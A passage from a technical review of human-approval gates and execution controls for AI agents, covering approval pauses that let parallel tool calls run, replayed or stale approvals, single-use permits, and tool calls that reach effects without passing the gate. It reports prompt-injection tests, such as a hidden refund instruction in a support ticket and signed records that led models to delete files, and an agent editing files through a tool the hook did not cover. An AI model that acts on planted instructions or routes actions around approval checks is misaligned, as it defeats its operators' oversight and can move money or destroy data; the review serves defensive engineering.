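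Khan also tested Temporal, a platform that records each completed step of a program so that the program can recover from crashes. Effects did not repeat on resume, but siblings still acted during a pause. Blocking tools still acted after a timeout, and they acted after cancellation unless they regularly checked in with the platform. Temporal documents how it handles cancellation and timeouts, and nothing in its documentation suggests that waiting for a person on one branch stops the others, so Khan doesn't count that behavior as a broken promise.

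### How often models propose such calls

A sibling leak can occur only when a model or the design of a workflow puts two actions in the same step. Khan gave five models ten tasks he had written, each with one consequential tool and two harmless lookups, and ran each task 100 times. He counted how often a model proposed the consequential call in the same turn as a lookup. He then ran four models through LangGraph on three tasks that tended to produce this pattern and recorded whether the consequential action happened during an approval pause.

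| Model | Consequential call beside a lookup, ten tasks | Leaks in live runs, three tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | – |
| DeepSeek (a different version in each test) | 0% | 0 of 300 |

The middle column leaves out runs in which the model never made the consequential call. Llama's figure also leaves out 117 runs in which the model invented tool names. Rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o produced the pattern in 75 of 100 runs on a clean-up task and never on a transfer task.

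The action leaked in 215 of the 1,200 live runs, every time a model proposed the pattern. In Khan's test workflow, the approval request was on one branch and the consequential action on a parallel one, so the 18% rate doesn't measure how often an action bypasses an approval attached to it. If the approval had been on the action's own branch, only the lookups should have run during the pause, and reading an order while an employee decides about its refund is usually harmless. The experiment shows that real models can trigger the leak in a workflow with this layout, but not how many developers build such workflows.

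Khan did not find this pattern on tasks he had not written. He recorded 431 turns with tool calls by GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Reddy and colleagues used. Of these turns, 71 included a consequential call, and none of those also included a lookup. The models mostly gathered information first and then made changes one at a time.

In 9 of its 52 turns with a consequential call, GPT-4o proposed two or more changes at once, while Claude never did. This is the more worrying pattern, because both calls have effects and pausing one does not stop the other. How often it happens depends heavily on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o five operations that each required two effects, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it proposed both in one turn in all 500 runs. Such tasks are common in the benchmark, whose own solutions require at least two changes in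 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks.

So the low rate on τ-bench reflects how two models behaved on one kind of work, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. An attacker can also raise the rate. When Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket, GPT-4o proposed the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none.

### Defects and mistaken assumptions

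PraisonAI's callback was plainly defective, since the project offered it for approval and it could not prevent anything. Khan is more cautious about the six frameworks. He calls their behavior a "contract mismatch" because operators assume stronger protection than the controls provide, and he leaves it to maintainers to judge whether each case is a bug.

The vendors' wording encourages that assumption. LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution", not one branch of it. OpenAI's guide to human review states that "the run pauses until you approve or reject it." A shop owner who reads this could reasonably expect the e-mail to wait too. However, the guide's step-by-step description guarantees only that the program will not execute the tool that needs review. Khan found no framework documentation that warns about siblings.

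One of LangGraph's maintainers opened an issue about a related fault, in which a function asks two questions and runs again after receiving only one answer. The project has merged a partial fix and, in January 2026, closed three related bugs, but the general issue was still open as an enhancement in July. Khan takes the issue as evidence that the maintainers want a pause to hold everything back. That reading is generous because the issue is about matching answers to questions, not about effects that happen during the pause. He cites no maintainer's reply about the sibling leak itself.

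Among public bug reports, Khan found 13 that directly describe failing stop controls: six about repetition on resume, five about parallel approvals and two about cancellation. None of the five reports about parallel approvals describes an action that took place while somebody was deciding. Khan points out that operators may not notice such an action or may blame the tool, which is plausible, but there is considerably better evidence that people have suffered from repeated effects.

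The e-mail in the refund example violates the execution rule only if the shop's policy requires approval for it, because the program then ran a call that nobody had accepted. If the policy lets the agent send e-mails freely, the framework worked as configured, and the shop should have required approval for that message or made it wait for the refund.

### SoundGate

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small separate program that each tool must ask immediately before it acts. The tool supplies the run's identifier, a key that names the effect, such as `refund:1042`, and whether the effect needs approval. SoundGate then decides as follows:

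```
function submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if run in cancelled:            return REFUSED
    if (run, key) in released:      return REFUSED    # it has had its turn
    if (run, key) in rejected:      return REFUSED
    if (run, key) in on_hold:       return HELD
    if needs_approval:
        add (run, key) to on_hold
        return HELD
    add (run, key) to released
    return RELEASE
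```

The tool acts only on RELEASE. An approval releases a held effect, and a rejection puts it on the rejected list permanently, which covers B1 and B2. The list of released effects prevents a resumed run from repeating one (B3). With the list of cancelled runs, SoundGate refuses a late worker thread's request to pay, though the thread may keep computing (B4).

The fourth test is missing from the paper's pseudocode. Khan's randomized testing showed that without it, a tool could resubmit a held effect, this time claiming that the effect needed no approval, and SoundGate would release it. He corrected the program so that resubmitting a held effect this way no longer releases it.

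SoundGate does not track whether a run is paused. It holds an effect only if the tool requires approval, so the customer would still receive the e-mail if the developer had marked it as not needing approval. In the main comparison, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked with SoundGate in place, but Khan had both moved the check outside the framework and required approval for the consequential action itself. Requiring approval for each effect inside the framework might have prevented the same leaks, since LangGraph alone had already held all 363 effects that came after a gate. SoundGate has a clearer advantage with late worker threads, which the Python frameworks' own cancellation did not stop.

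"Run once" also depends on each refund having its own key and keeping it across retries. If a program creates a new key each time it retries, SoundGate treats the retry as a new effect and can release the refund twice, unless an employee has to approve it and notices the duplicate. If two different refunds share a key, SoundGate refuses the second, so a legitimate partial refund on the same order needs its own key.

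More precisely, SoundGate's rule is "at most once". It records the release before the tool contacts the payment provider. If the provider is down at that moment, SoundGate refuses a retry under the same key, and the customer goes unpaid until someone intervenes. A tool can also still pay after a cancellation if it received its release just before the cancellation arrived.

### What Khan verified, and the cost

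Khan checked the decision logic with formal methods, which prove properties of a mathematical model or search all its possible states. One tool searched every order of events for up to four runs with three keys each, about 75 million states, and found no violation. A proof then extended the result to any number of runs and keys. The search also exposed a second defect, which Khan also fixed. If a rejection arrived after a release, SoundGate listed the same effect as both released and rejected.

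These proofs concern a model, not the program people would install. To connect the two, Khan ran both on the same 12 million random operations and found no difference in their answers or internal state after any operation. He also tested possible orderings of two competing threads in the actual program. This is unusually thorough for such a small tool, but Khan calls it evidence from testing, not a proof of the code.

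SoundGate adds little time compared with the actions it controls. A request takes about 53 microseconds on one machine if SoundGate keeps its lists in memory. Writing each decision to disk before answering, so that a crash cannot erase it, raises this to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. In that mode, SoundGate handled about 12,000 requests a second from 128 simultaneous clients. Connecting a tool takes 22 lines of code in Python and 42 in JavaScript, but finding every tool that needs this code is likely to take longer than writing it.

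To test whether SoundGate interferes with ordinary work, Khan ran 20 retail episodes from τ-bench with it and 20 without, approving every change immediately. SoundGate allowed all 20 changes, and each check took about a millisecond in episodes that lasted more than half a minute. Eight episodes ended differently, five of them worse with SoundGate. Khan attributes this to randomness in the models. That is probably right, since SoundGate refused nothing, but 20 episodes are too few to rule out a small drop in performance.

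All of these guarantees depend on complete mediation, meaning that every tool call passes through SoundGate. An e-mail tool that the developer forgot to connect still runs unchecked, unless the operating system blocks network routes that bypass SoundGate. The integration must also report every cancellation and timeout. Otherwise, SoundGate still treats the run as active and cannot distinguish its late refund from any other. If SoundGate is unreachable, the connecting code fails closed.

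## Deferred and revised calls that run without a new decision

A refund that the gate neither accepts nor refuses has to wait. While it waits, the program must store the call, keep track of the time, survive restarts and match the eventual answer to the right call. A mistake in any of these tasks can cause the refund to run even though nobody accepted it.

### The states of a held call

A call starts as proposed and may then become held, accepted, refused, expired or executed. The table shows which state may follow which.

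| From | To held | To accepted | To refused | To expired | To executed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| proposed | yes | yes | yes | yes | forbidden |
| held | – | only on a new verdict | yes | yes | forbidden |
| accepted | forbidden | – | if the gate withdraws its accept | yes | once |
| refused | forbidden | forbidden | – | forbidden | forbidden |
| expired | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | – | forbidden |
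| executed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

The dangerous mistakes are those that end in accepted or executed. Marking a refused call as expired, for example, only muddles the log.

A revise verdict moves the original call to the refused state. The agent's new version starts as a separate call in the proposed state, so revision doesn't require a state of its own.

### When to hold a call and what ends the hold

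Errico makes deferral a verdict of its own, separate from a request for human approval. It is meant for calls whose risk the gate can't yet judge, such as an agent changing a system's credentials outside the usual maintenance window. The change may be legitimate, but the gate would be guessing if it allowed or refused it. The specification requires a gate to defer in three situations:

- A rule depends on information that the session doesn't contain yet. A refund rule might ask whether the warehouse has received the broken goods when nobody has recorded that.
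- Two rules of equal priority disagree.
- The gate computes a confidence score, and the score falls below the operator's threshold.

The hold lasts until the missing information arrives, a further check succeeds, or the gate can apply constraints that make the call safe. It must also have a time limit, after which the program must deny the call by default and must never run it. For requests to a human approver, Errico only recommends denial at the time limit. But a separate rule requires the call to wait for a decision, so running an unanswered request would still break the specification.

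Any call that depends on the held one must also wait, such as an e-mail sending the customer the refund's confirmation number. Unrelated calls should proceed. Errico also requires a limit on held calls, beyond which the gate denies new ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a survey of approval in agent runtimes, found that a single model turn could raise 20 pending approvals in the five runtimes with a built-in pause. A limit would be useful here because an employee facing 20 requests at once may not read each one carefully.

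*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) attaches a condition and a deadline to each deferral. If the condition is met before the deadline, the call proceeds without another evaluation; otherwise, the gate evaluates it again. The gate has in effect accepted the call in advance, which is safe only if nothing else relevant changes during the wait. For example, while a refund is waiting for the warehouse to confirm a return, an employee may refund the customer manually. Running the gate again when the confirmation arrives would catch the duplicate.

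### Silence that counts as approval

An integration can turn a missing answer into consent with one comparison:

```
answer = wait_for_approver(call, limit = 24 hours)  # null if nobody answers
if answer != "reject":
    issue_refund(order, amount, card)
```

If a system treats a review timeout as approval, a refund awaiting review could go out after a day because the approver is on holiday. This failure is possible but not documented. OpenAI advises developers of cybersecurity agents to fail closed if a review times out. *Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026), an individual's draft proposal to the internet standards body IETF, requires that a timeout never trigger a charge.

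The default for an outage is a separate choice from the default for held calls. An outage can affect any call, but the gate has already flagged held calls as doubtful, so a larger share of them should probably be refused.

### Approvals that outlive their purpose

An approval needs an expiry time because the facts behind it can change. The program must check that time when the tool starts, not only when the employee clicks. For example, an approval might expire at noon. The employee clicks at 11:58, but a busy queue delays the refund until 12:05. If the program checks the expiry time only at the click, the refund runs on an expired approval.

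A call could also run on an expired approval, and AegisAgent has tests against this. Its server refuses to approve, edit or use an expired approval. A test of its client library checks that a call does not run if its approval was granted but has since expired.

A request can also become stale before its time limit. If a user stops an agent but an approval request stays on the screen, a late click on "Allow" runs the step after the stop, according to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026). It says a stop must withdraw every open approval request from that turn. To test this, it recommends stopping the agent 30 times with a request open, since a race may not appear on the first attempt. The test should order events by sequence number, because timestamps can't show which of two events in the same millisecond came first.

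*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists a related fault in which a stop withdraws the request, but the program sends the model "denied, do not retry" as if the user had refused. The model may then abandon work that the user still wants.

### Restarts that lose the pending call

If a program restarts while a refund is waiting for approval, the documented failures mostly lose the pending call instead of running it without approval. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) examined this in Deep Agents, an agent framework. An agent rebuilt with the same saved state and conversation thread still had the pending call, and the matching approval applied to it. If the store was empty, the pending call was lost. An approval sent on the wrong thread left the requests on both threads waiting.

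*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found that CrewAI 1.15.37, a later version than the one Khan tested, recorded each approval but sometimes failed to schedule the approved step again after a pause. It omitted 336 of 672 approved effects, although it correctly suppressed all 672 rejected ones. The approval and the business data were intact, but the program had lost its record that it still had to return to the approved branch. Restoring that record and fixing how the program finished its parallel branches allowed all 672 approved effects to complete.

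Neither failure results in an unapproved refund, but recovering from one could. If an administrator wrote a script that found unpaid refunds in the log and sent them straight to the dispatcher, it would also pay refunds that were still waiting for a decision. The fix is to send recovered calls back through the gate.

Losing the record that an approval has been used is more dangerous. In five entries of its survey, *Approve What, Exactly?* found that an approval worked twice if someone restored the run to an earlier state and resumed it. The runtime recorded the approval's use only within the run, so the rollback erased that record. The approval itself had no expiry or single-use number that could have stopped the second execution.

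*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a design for confining coding agents. The design saves the number of each accepted request to disk before authentication succeeds, so a restart can't make an old request look new. It also rejects any request signed before its latest start.

A crash may also come after the payment provider has sent the money but before the program has recorded it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tested similar gaps by ending a process at three points, five times each, and asking a new process whether work could continue:

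| Where the first process ended | New process allowed work to continue |
| --- | --- |
| before the change | 0 of 5 |
| after the change, before its final record | 0 of 5 |
| after the final record | 5 of 5 |

In the middle case, the change had happened but the new process couldn't confirm it, so the work waited for somebody to reconcile the records. A refund program should likewise check with the payment provider whether the refund went through before trying again.

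### Retries with different arguments

A retry can skip the gate even when the first attempt went through it. Suppose the gate accepts a refund to the customer's card, but the provider reports that the card has been closed. An error handler then substitutes another card from the customer's account and calls `issue_refund` directly, so the revised call goes from proposed to executed without a decision from the gate.

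A retry could also run without a new decision. *Agenra* (2026), a language for controlling agents' permissions, prevents this by using up the permit even when the tool fails, so any retry needs a new one. Das also tells operators to check that their logs show a denial, not a retry that skipped the check, when the arguments differ from the approved ones.

The drawback is that an employee may have to review a call again after a brief network fault. This matters mainly for human approval, because an automatic gate can repeat its check with little compute.

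### A $500 refund that should have been $50

Suppose an office orders ten kettles for $500 and reports that one is broken. The agent proposes refunding the whole order. The gate returns "revise" with a proposed refund of $50, the price of one kettle. The original $500 request is A, and the new $50 request is B.

| Step | Wrongly pays $500 | Pays $50 unchecked | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
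| 1 | agent proposes A for $500 | agent proposes A for $500 | agent proposes A for $500 |
| 2 | gate asks for $50 | gate asks for $50 | gate asks for $50, and A becomes refused |
| 3 | integration changes the displayed amount but keeps A in its queue | agent proposes B for $50 | agent proposes B for $50 |
| 4 | integration marks the request as settled | integration reuses the earlier review | gate checks B and accepts it |
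| 5 | dispatcher runs A | dispatcher runs B | dispatcher runs B once |

In the first sequence, the program has two copies of the amount and corrects only one. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that saves the complete call before asking for approval and restores it unchanged afterwards. This stops anyone from changing the arguments after approval. But if the reviewer asks for a revision, the saved copy still contains $500, so the program must discard that copy.

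A live test in *Resume Means Resume* (2026) produced a closely related failure. A tool ran with the value 10 after it was approved. A second resume then supplied an edited decision, but the program reused the first decision and ran the tool with 10 again. In the kettle example, trying to correct a $500 refund this way could pay a second $500.

The second sequence can be harmful even though it pays the amount that the gate suggested. The agent could have changed the card as well as the amount, or an employee could have paid the $50 while the agent was rewriting the call. The gate suggested a change to A but had not approved the revised call.

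According to OSV's *GHSA-ffp3-3562-8cv3* (2026), the PraisonAI framework remembered approvals by tool name alone. Once a user had approved a harmless shell command such as `ls -la`, every later shell command in that execution context ran without a prompt. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-60087* describes the same caching in versions before 1.6.78, where approval of a harmless operation could cover a later file write with different arguments. If a refund tool worked this way, approving a $5 refund would also approve A and B.

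GitLab's proposal for its coding agent, *Duo should remember command/tool approvals*, uses a narrower rule. Approving a low-risk tool covers all later uses, but approving a dangerous tool covers only later calls with exactly the same arguments. That works for a developer who runs `npm install` several times a day, but it would be wrong for refunds, since a second $50 refund to the same card is a separate payment.

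Some products don't give reviewers an option to revise a call. In the approval example from Agno, an agent framework, an agent asks to refund a customer $500, and the reviewer can confirm the request or reject it with a reason. A reviewer who wants to refund $50 instead can reject the call and give that as the reason. This works as long as the agent's next refund call also pauses for approval, so that the reviewer decides on the new amount before the call runs.

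### Binding an accept to one call

The dispatcher can enforce the correct sequence if each accept comes with a permit that is valid for only one call. The permit contains a digest, an expiry time and a single-use number (a nonce). A digest is a short fingerprint computed from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different one. The gate signs the permit so the agent can't create its own.

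```
permit = sign({
    digest:  hash(canonical("issue_refund", arguments)),
    expires: now() + 10 minutes,
    number:  new_random_number()
})

function run_once(permit, tool, arguments):
    require signature_is_valid(permit)
    require permit.digest == hash(canonical(tool, arguments))
    require now() < permit.expires
    require mark_used(permit.number)   # succeeds only the first time
    return run(tool, arguments)
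```

If the gate accepts B and the dispatcher tries to run A, the digests differ and `run_once` stops before the payment. In a similar example from Das, a permit for a refund of 12.00 must not authorize one of 1,200.00. *Approve What, Exactly?* found this protection in OpenAI's Agents SDK, which ties a call's identifier to one set of arguments and rejects a resumed run if the arguments have changed.

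The `canonical` step writes equivalent calls in the same form before the program computes the digest. Without it, a harmless change in field order could make the dispatcher reject an approved refund. But the canonical form must include every argument that matters, because if it leaves out the card, for example, one permit covers a payment to any card.

Das's draft also ties a permit to the current policy version and to a particular dispatcher. If the shop lowers its refund limit while an approved call is waiting, the old permit stops working even though it hasn't expired.

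The dispatcher must mark the number as used before it starts the tool. Otherwise, as *PACE* (2026) points out, someone could replay a permit while the first call is still running. The marking must also be atomic, so that two simultaneous attempts can't both succeed. AegisAgent tests this by having two attempts use the same approval at once and checking that only one succeeds.

Das's pseudocode marks the permit as used and runs the tool in one atomic step. This works when both changes are in the same database, but the step normally can't include an outside payment provider. If the program pays first and crashes before marking the permit, it could pay twice. For refunds, it is usually safer to mark the permit first, as SoundGate does, and have someone reconcile any unfinished refunds.

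A single-use number doesn't stop the agent from proposing the same action again. Suppose the provider pays a $50 refund but its confirmation never arrives. The agent treats the refund as failed and proposes it again, and the gate issues a new permit with a new number. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) calls this "semantic replay", and it can happen without an attacker. Preventing it requires a lasting record of the effect itself, similar to SoundGate's list of released effects.

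### The test of 452 second uses

In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (August 2026, revised October), Leong tested whether a permit could be used twice. Each permit, which Leong calls a token, carried a digest of the arguments and a single-use number. As soon as a model had used a token, the test program presented it to the same issuer again. The issuer rejected all 452 second uses because their numbers were already on its list.

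All 452 attempts exercised the same rule in the same process under much the same conditions, and the check is deterministic. The result shows that this rule worked, but a few attempts would have shown almost as much.

Leong did not test whether a used token still counts as used after a restart or in another session. The restart case matters for the rollback failures in *Approve What, Exactly?*, where restoring an earlier state made an approval usable again. Leong tested simultaneous replay on the checking component alone, but did not test races across the whole path from the check to the tool. Outsiders can't yet run these missing tests on Leong's program, because Leong has not released the code and has withdrawn an earlier statement that it was available.

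Other tests in the paper exposed a defect in an expiry check. The program accepted signed memory records less than 300 seconds old, and a record dated 600 seconds in the future passed:

```
age = now − issued = −600 seconds
−600 < 300, so the record counts as fresh
```

Leong fixed this by rejecting records dated more than five seconds in the future. An attacker would have needed the signing key or an authorized signer to exploit the flaw, but a badly set clock could cause the same error.

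In a sandbox experiment, tokens authorized deletions within a folder rather than one exact deletion. Hostile content in a validly signed record led models to delete files inside the permitted folder in 31 of 42 trials. The token check allowed these deletions, as designed, because each was within the token's scope. A permit for "refunds of up to $500 on this order" would have the same weakness, since the agent could pay $500 after the gate had requested approval for $50.

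## Calls that never reach the check

A single-use permit protects a refund only if the code that starts the payment checks for the permit. If the agent can also refund order 1042 through a function that doesn't check, the permit's digest, expiry time and single-use number offer no protection. This bypass path is harder to notice than a broken gate because the gate still returns correct verdicts on every call it receives, its log contains no errors, and its tests pass.

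### How a program acquires a second route

In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, Markus Eisele describes a bypass path he created by accident. He wanted IBM's coding agent Bob Shell to edit Java source files but leave the application's configuration alone, so he attached a hook to the tool `write_file` that checked the path of each edit. The agent made the changes he asked for and the test passed. When he read the tool calls, he found that the agent had made both edits with another tool, `apply_diff`, and the hook had never run. Both files were in permitted folders, so the hook would have allowed the edits if it had run.

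Eisele extended the hook to four editing tools. It then wrongly blocked an edit because the tool's arguments weren't in the field named in the documentation. He noticed that error on his next attempt, but nothing had shown him earlier that the hook was missing a tool. Shell commands can also change files, and he left them outside the hook for the experiment. A shop makes the same mistake if it requires approval for `issue_refund` but not for `adjust_order`, which can also refund money by lowering a price after payment.

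A tool call can also miss a check when more than one agent is involved. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, one agent can hand a conversation to another that has its own instructions and tools. According to OpenAI, input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output, and tool guardrails only on the function tools that the developer attached them to. Suppose a front-desk agent passes complaints to a returns agent. The developer tests the front-desk agent with a fraudulent message, and the input guardrail stops it. That test doesn't cover the case where the returns agent reads a fraudulent note in the order history and calls its own refund tool.

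According to OpenAI, the SDK's tool guardrails also don't apply to the handoff itself, to hosted tools (which run on OpenAI's side), or to the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying patches. Approval requests work more reliably across agents, since they pause the run even when the tool is called after a handoff or inside a nested agent.

Other tools come from outside the program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard from Anthropic that lets a separate server offer tools to an agent. A reviewer can read the shop's code, find a check on every function in it, and miss a refund tool that the payment company's server provides. Add-on gates may not cover these tools either. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, the documentation for a commercial gate, excludes MCP, hosted tools, agents used as tools, and computer and shell tools. The Python version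 attaches one of the SDK's own tool guardrails, which probably explains many of these exclusions.

### Checks that depend on the path

Calls to even a single tool can take several routes if the program reads the model's replies in more than one way. SWE-agent, a coding agent, allows one action per reply but enforces this only in the parser for function calls. A developer whose model uses function calls will see the rule hold every time, even though SWE-agent doesn't enforce it for models that write their actions in a different format.

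Weng and colleagues call this a path-dependent check, one that the program enforces on its main path but not on every path. When they compared expected and actual checks, they found 101 of these gaps, only 6% of all the gaps they found, at 81 call sites in 28 of the 40 agents.

Weng and colleagues judged 30 of the 101 exploitable. When they assumed that the program enforced the missing condition, the attack became narrower in 23 cases but was never stopped. Finding one unchecked path is therefore a reason to look for others nearby as well as to patch it. For example, an earlier security fix to gpt-researcher, a program that writes research reports, made two of its display functions clean their output but missed a third, in the chat panel. When Weng and colleagues tested the chat panel, planted content ran in a real browser in all five runs.

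They also found that khoj, a personal assistant, starts tools without going through its authorization check. In ten attempts, they never got the model to make a harmful call. It refused four times, ignored the planted text four times and used the wrong format twice. The model's behaviour prevented the calls, and another model might behave differently. A team that tested only the finished product might wrongly conclude that the authorization worked.

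### Fallbacks and special modes

Error handlers add routes to a tool call that are easy to overlook. Examples are the handler that retries a refund on another card and a parser that fails to read a structured tool call, then searches the surrounding text for something that looks like one. Weng and colleagues advise framework maintainers never to fall back to free text. Their study doesn't estimate how common these routes are because it doesn't count fallbacks as a separate pattern. A fallback runs only after something else has failed, which seldom happens in a test unless somebody causes it, so the code can look correct when only the main path has been tested.

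A setting, like a second function, can let calls bypass the check. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) concerns Gemini CLI, whose auto-approve mode could bypass the user's list of permitted tools. The security company Aikido lists version 0.39.1 as the fix.

A mode for unattended work should stop asking the user for approval but still block forbidden calls. If one switch controls both, a developer who tests with approval on will see every forbidden call blocked, but the overnight job will run in the untested mode, where those calls are allowed.

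### Listing every route to a refund

Complete mediation is a claim about all routes, so a developer has to find them before gating them. It helps to start from the effect. "Which of our tools have a check?" produces a list of tools, while "what can move money?" also turns up scripts and credentials. For an imaginary shop, the list might look like this:

| Route to a refund | Gated? | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
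| agent calls `issue_refund` | yes | – |
| agent lowers a price with `adjust_order` | no | send it through the same gate |
| returns agent uses its own refund function | no | replace it with the gated one |
| payment company's MCP server offers a refund tool | no | disable it or gate it |
| agent runs a shell command that uses the payment key | no | keep the key away from the shell |
| nightly script retries failed refunds | no | send each retry through the gate |
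| agent looks up the status of a refund | not needed | – |

Six of the seven routes can move money, but the shop has gated only one. The route in the last row needs no gate as long as the gate is meant only to control payments.

The next step is to search the code for anything that reaches the tool, the payment company or the credential:

```
issue_refund(            direct calls to the tool
tools_by_name            tables from which a dispatcher picks a tool
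refunds.create           calls to the payment company's library
PAYMENT_KEY              code that can read the credential
subprocess               code that can start other programs
```

The second search matters because a search for direct calls would miss the most heavily used route in the program. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found that LangGraph and LlamaIndex start a tool by looking up the name the model supplied in a table and running whatever function they find there, so the text `issue_refund(` never occurs at that point.

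Searching one repository also won't find a program elsewhere in the company that has a copy of the payment key. The payment provider's list of active keys is a useful second source.

Once the developer has found the routes, it is best to leave only one function that can start the tool and to hide it from the rest of the program. In Python, hiding a function is mostly a convention. Rust enforces it, but any function in a package can still call one marked as visible within that package, so the developer has to search the package for such calls as well.

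### A count that replaced a claim of 100%

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gate inside the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system that Son wrote for AI agents. The kernel is the most privileged part of an operating system. An earlier version of the paper claimed "123 paths, 100% mediated". Son withdrew that claim in July 2026 after he rebuilt the program that counts the paths. The rebuilt program counted 59 paths, of which 43 were mediated.

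Son's program runs inside the operating system and lists each route from an agent to the system and the mechanism that checks it. For the 20 registered MCP tools, it also sends a trial call through the gate, without running the tool, to confirm that the gate returns a verdict. The other 39 routes are system calls (requests from an ordinary program to the kernel) and functions that the system offers to sandboxed agents (programs confined to a restricted environment).

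| Kind of route | Total | Gated | Only reads information | Touches nothing protected | Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functions for sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Registered MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Ten of the 16 unmediated paths need no verdict under Son's policy, because they only read system information or don't reach any resource the gate protects. The other six reach protected resources. Judging by their names, they store and retrieve data and send and receive messages. Son plans to gate them in a later release.

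Without the ten harmless paths, the gate covers 43 of 49, or 88%. That is a fairer figure than 43 of 59, but neither percentage is a good measure of safety, because an agent that can use even one open path can bypass the gate. Son's design gives sandboxed agents no way to make system calls directly, so the six open paths should matter mainly for programs outside the sandbox. Readers can work this out only because Son published the breakdown.

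The count covers only routes on which the agent makes a request and waits for the answer, and it assumes that the sandbox and kernel have no exploitable bugs. The kernel has about 194,000 lines of Rust, all running with the same privilege as the gate. That is probably too much code to meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to test completely.

### Where to put the gate

A developer who gates each route separately has to maintain a list of routes, and the next tool added may not be on it. The alternative is to put the gate at a point that many routes share. There are four usual places, which differ in how much information about a call is available to the gate.

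| Place | What the gate can inspect | What can go around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The framework's dispatcher | tool name, arguments, session | scripts, other dispatchers, whatever a tool does once it is running |
| A network gateway | destination and, after decryption, content of each request | changes to local files, traffic on other routes |
| The operating system | files opened, programs started, connections made | tools that run on someone else's machine |
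| The holder of the only credentials | requests to one service | every other service, and any second key |

### In the dispatcher

The dispatcher is the best place to interpret a call, because the details are available there, such as a refund of $80 on order 1042 to a particular card. To find out whether common software uses this information, Mellafe Zuvic reviewed the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks the values in each call against a policy before the tool runs. LangChain offers a human approval step, but the developer has to add it.

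His own gate, ScopeGate, runs a fixed series of checks. It confirms that the tool is in the policy, that the account and other restricted values are on the list of permitted values, that the amount is within the limit, and that a key to prevent duplicates is present if the tool needs one. A failed check or an error at any stage blocks the call. No model takes part in the decision, and the operator must write the policy without using any model output, since text that corrupts a call could otherwise also corrupt the policy.

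In the main demonstration, a fixed tool call was written to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default dispatcher made the change in a simulated payment system, and ScopeGate refused the identical call. Mellafe Zuvic then tried 48 prepared variations, such as altered spellings, wrong data types and strange amounts, and ScopeGate allowed none. In another test, a model received the reason for each refusal and tried again, for 40 rounds. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorized calls the model produced.

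The prepared variations did expose a fault in an earlier version. Floating-point arithmetic has a special value, NaN ("not a number"), and any comparison of size with it is false:

```
if amount > limit: refuse                # NaN > 500 is false: the call runs
if not (0 <= amount <= limit): refuse    # the inner test is false: the call stops
```

This is the same as the difference between testing for "refuse" and testing for "accept". The corrected version allows an amount only if it is a finite number within the range.

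ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test, but ten is too few to establish much. A gate that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow all ten in about one of every 18 such tests. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't report how much time the check adds, but it should be very little, since the code only looks up and compares values. Writing and maintaining the lists and limits takes more effort.

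These tests sent each call to ScopeGate and recorded its response, so they did not measure coverage or test calls that take another route. Mellafe Zuvic writes that the protection holds as long as every call with a side effect passes through the gate.

### At a network gateway

A gateway can inspect requests from any program whose traffic it carries, including a script the dispatcher never handled. It is a good place to check refunds, because the money moves only when a request reaches the payment company.

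Without decryption, a gateway can read only the address and port of an encrypted connection, so installing a software package and leaking a customer list can look alike. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a gate for coding agents with a decrypting proxy that gives it the full web address and content of each encrypted web request. In 100 attacks that used the network, the gate's model wrongly classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 2. AgentSentinel, an earlier system whose model did not receive the full web address or content, made that mistake in 32. The two systems differ in other ways too, but a model is unlikely to recognize stolen data without access to the content of the request.

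Decryption adds work for the operator. Every program has to trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy then handles passwords and customer data in readable form. The operator must also block direct connections, or programs can bypass the proxy. AgentBouncer refuses every connection except those to the proxy and those within the machine. For connections that don't use web protocols, its proxy can still identify only the destination.

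A gateway can't stop a program from deleting a local file, and it may lack the information needed to assess a refund. For example, a request to pay $80 includes the amount but may not show that the customer returned nothing.

### In the operating system

A tool may do more than its name and arguments suggest. Joos and Pradel give the example of `validate_patch`, a tool from an untrusted supplier that checks a proposed code change as advertised but also deletes a system file. A gate in the dispatcher accepts the call because it looks harmless. The tool's own code then deletes the file without going through the dispatcher again.

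AgentBouncer intercepts system calls, so it can check the deletion separately from the rest of the tool's work. The Linux kernel pauses each relevant call and passes it to AgentBouncer, which allows or denies the call before it runs. In this example, AgentBouncer denied the deletion and the agent finished its task.

A single coding task produced 28,167 such decisions on average, far too many to send to a model. A prepared list of trusted files and programs settled 96.7% of them, and stored answers to earlier questions settled nearly all the rest. The model decided about eight per task, based on whether the operation was safe and whether the task needed it. When the need was doubtful, the operation had to be more clearly safe.

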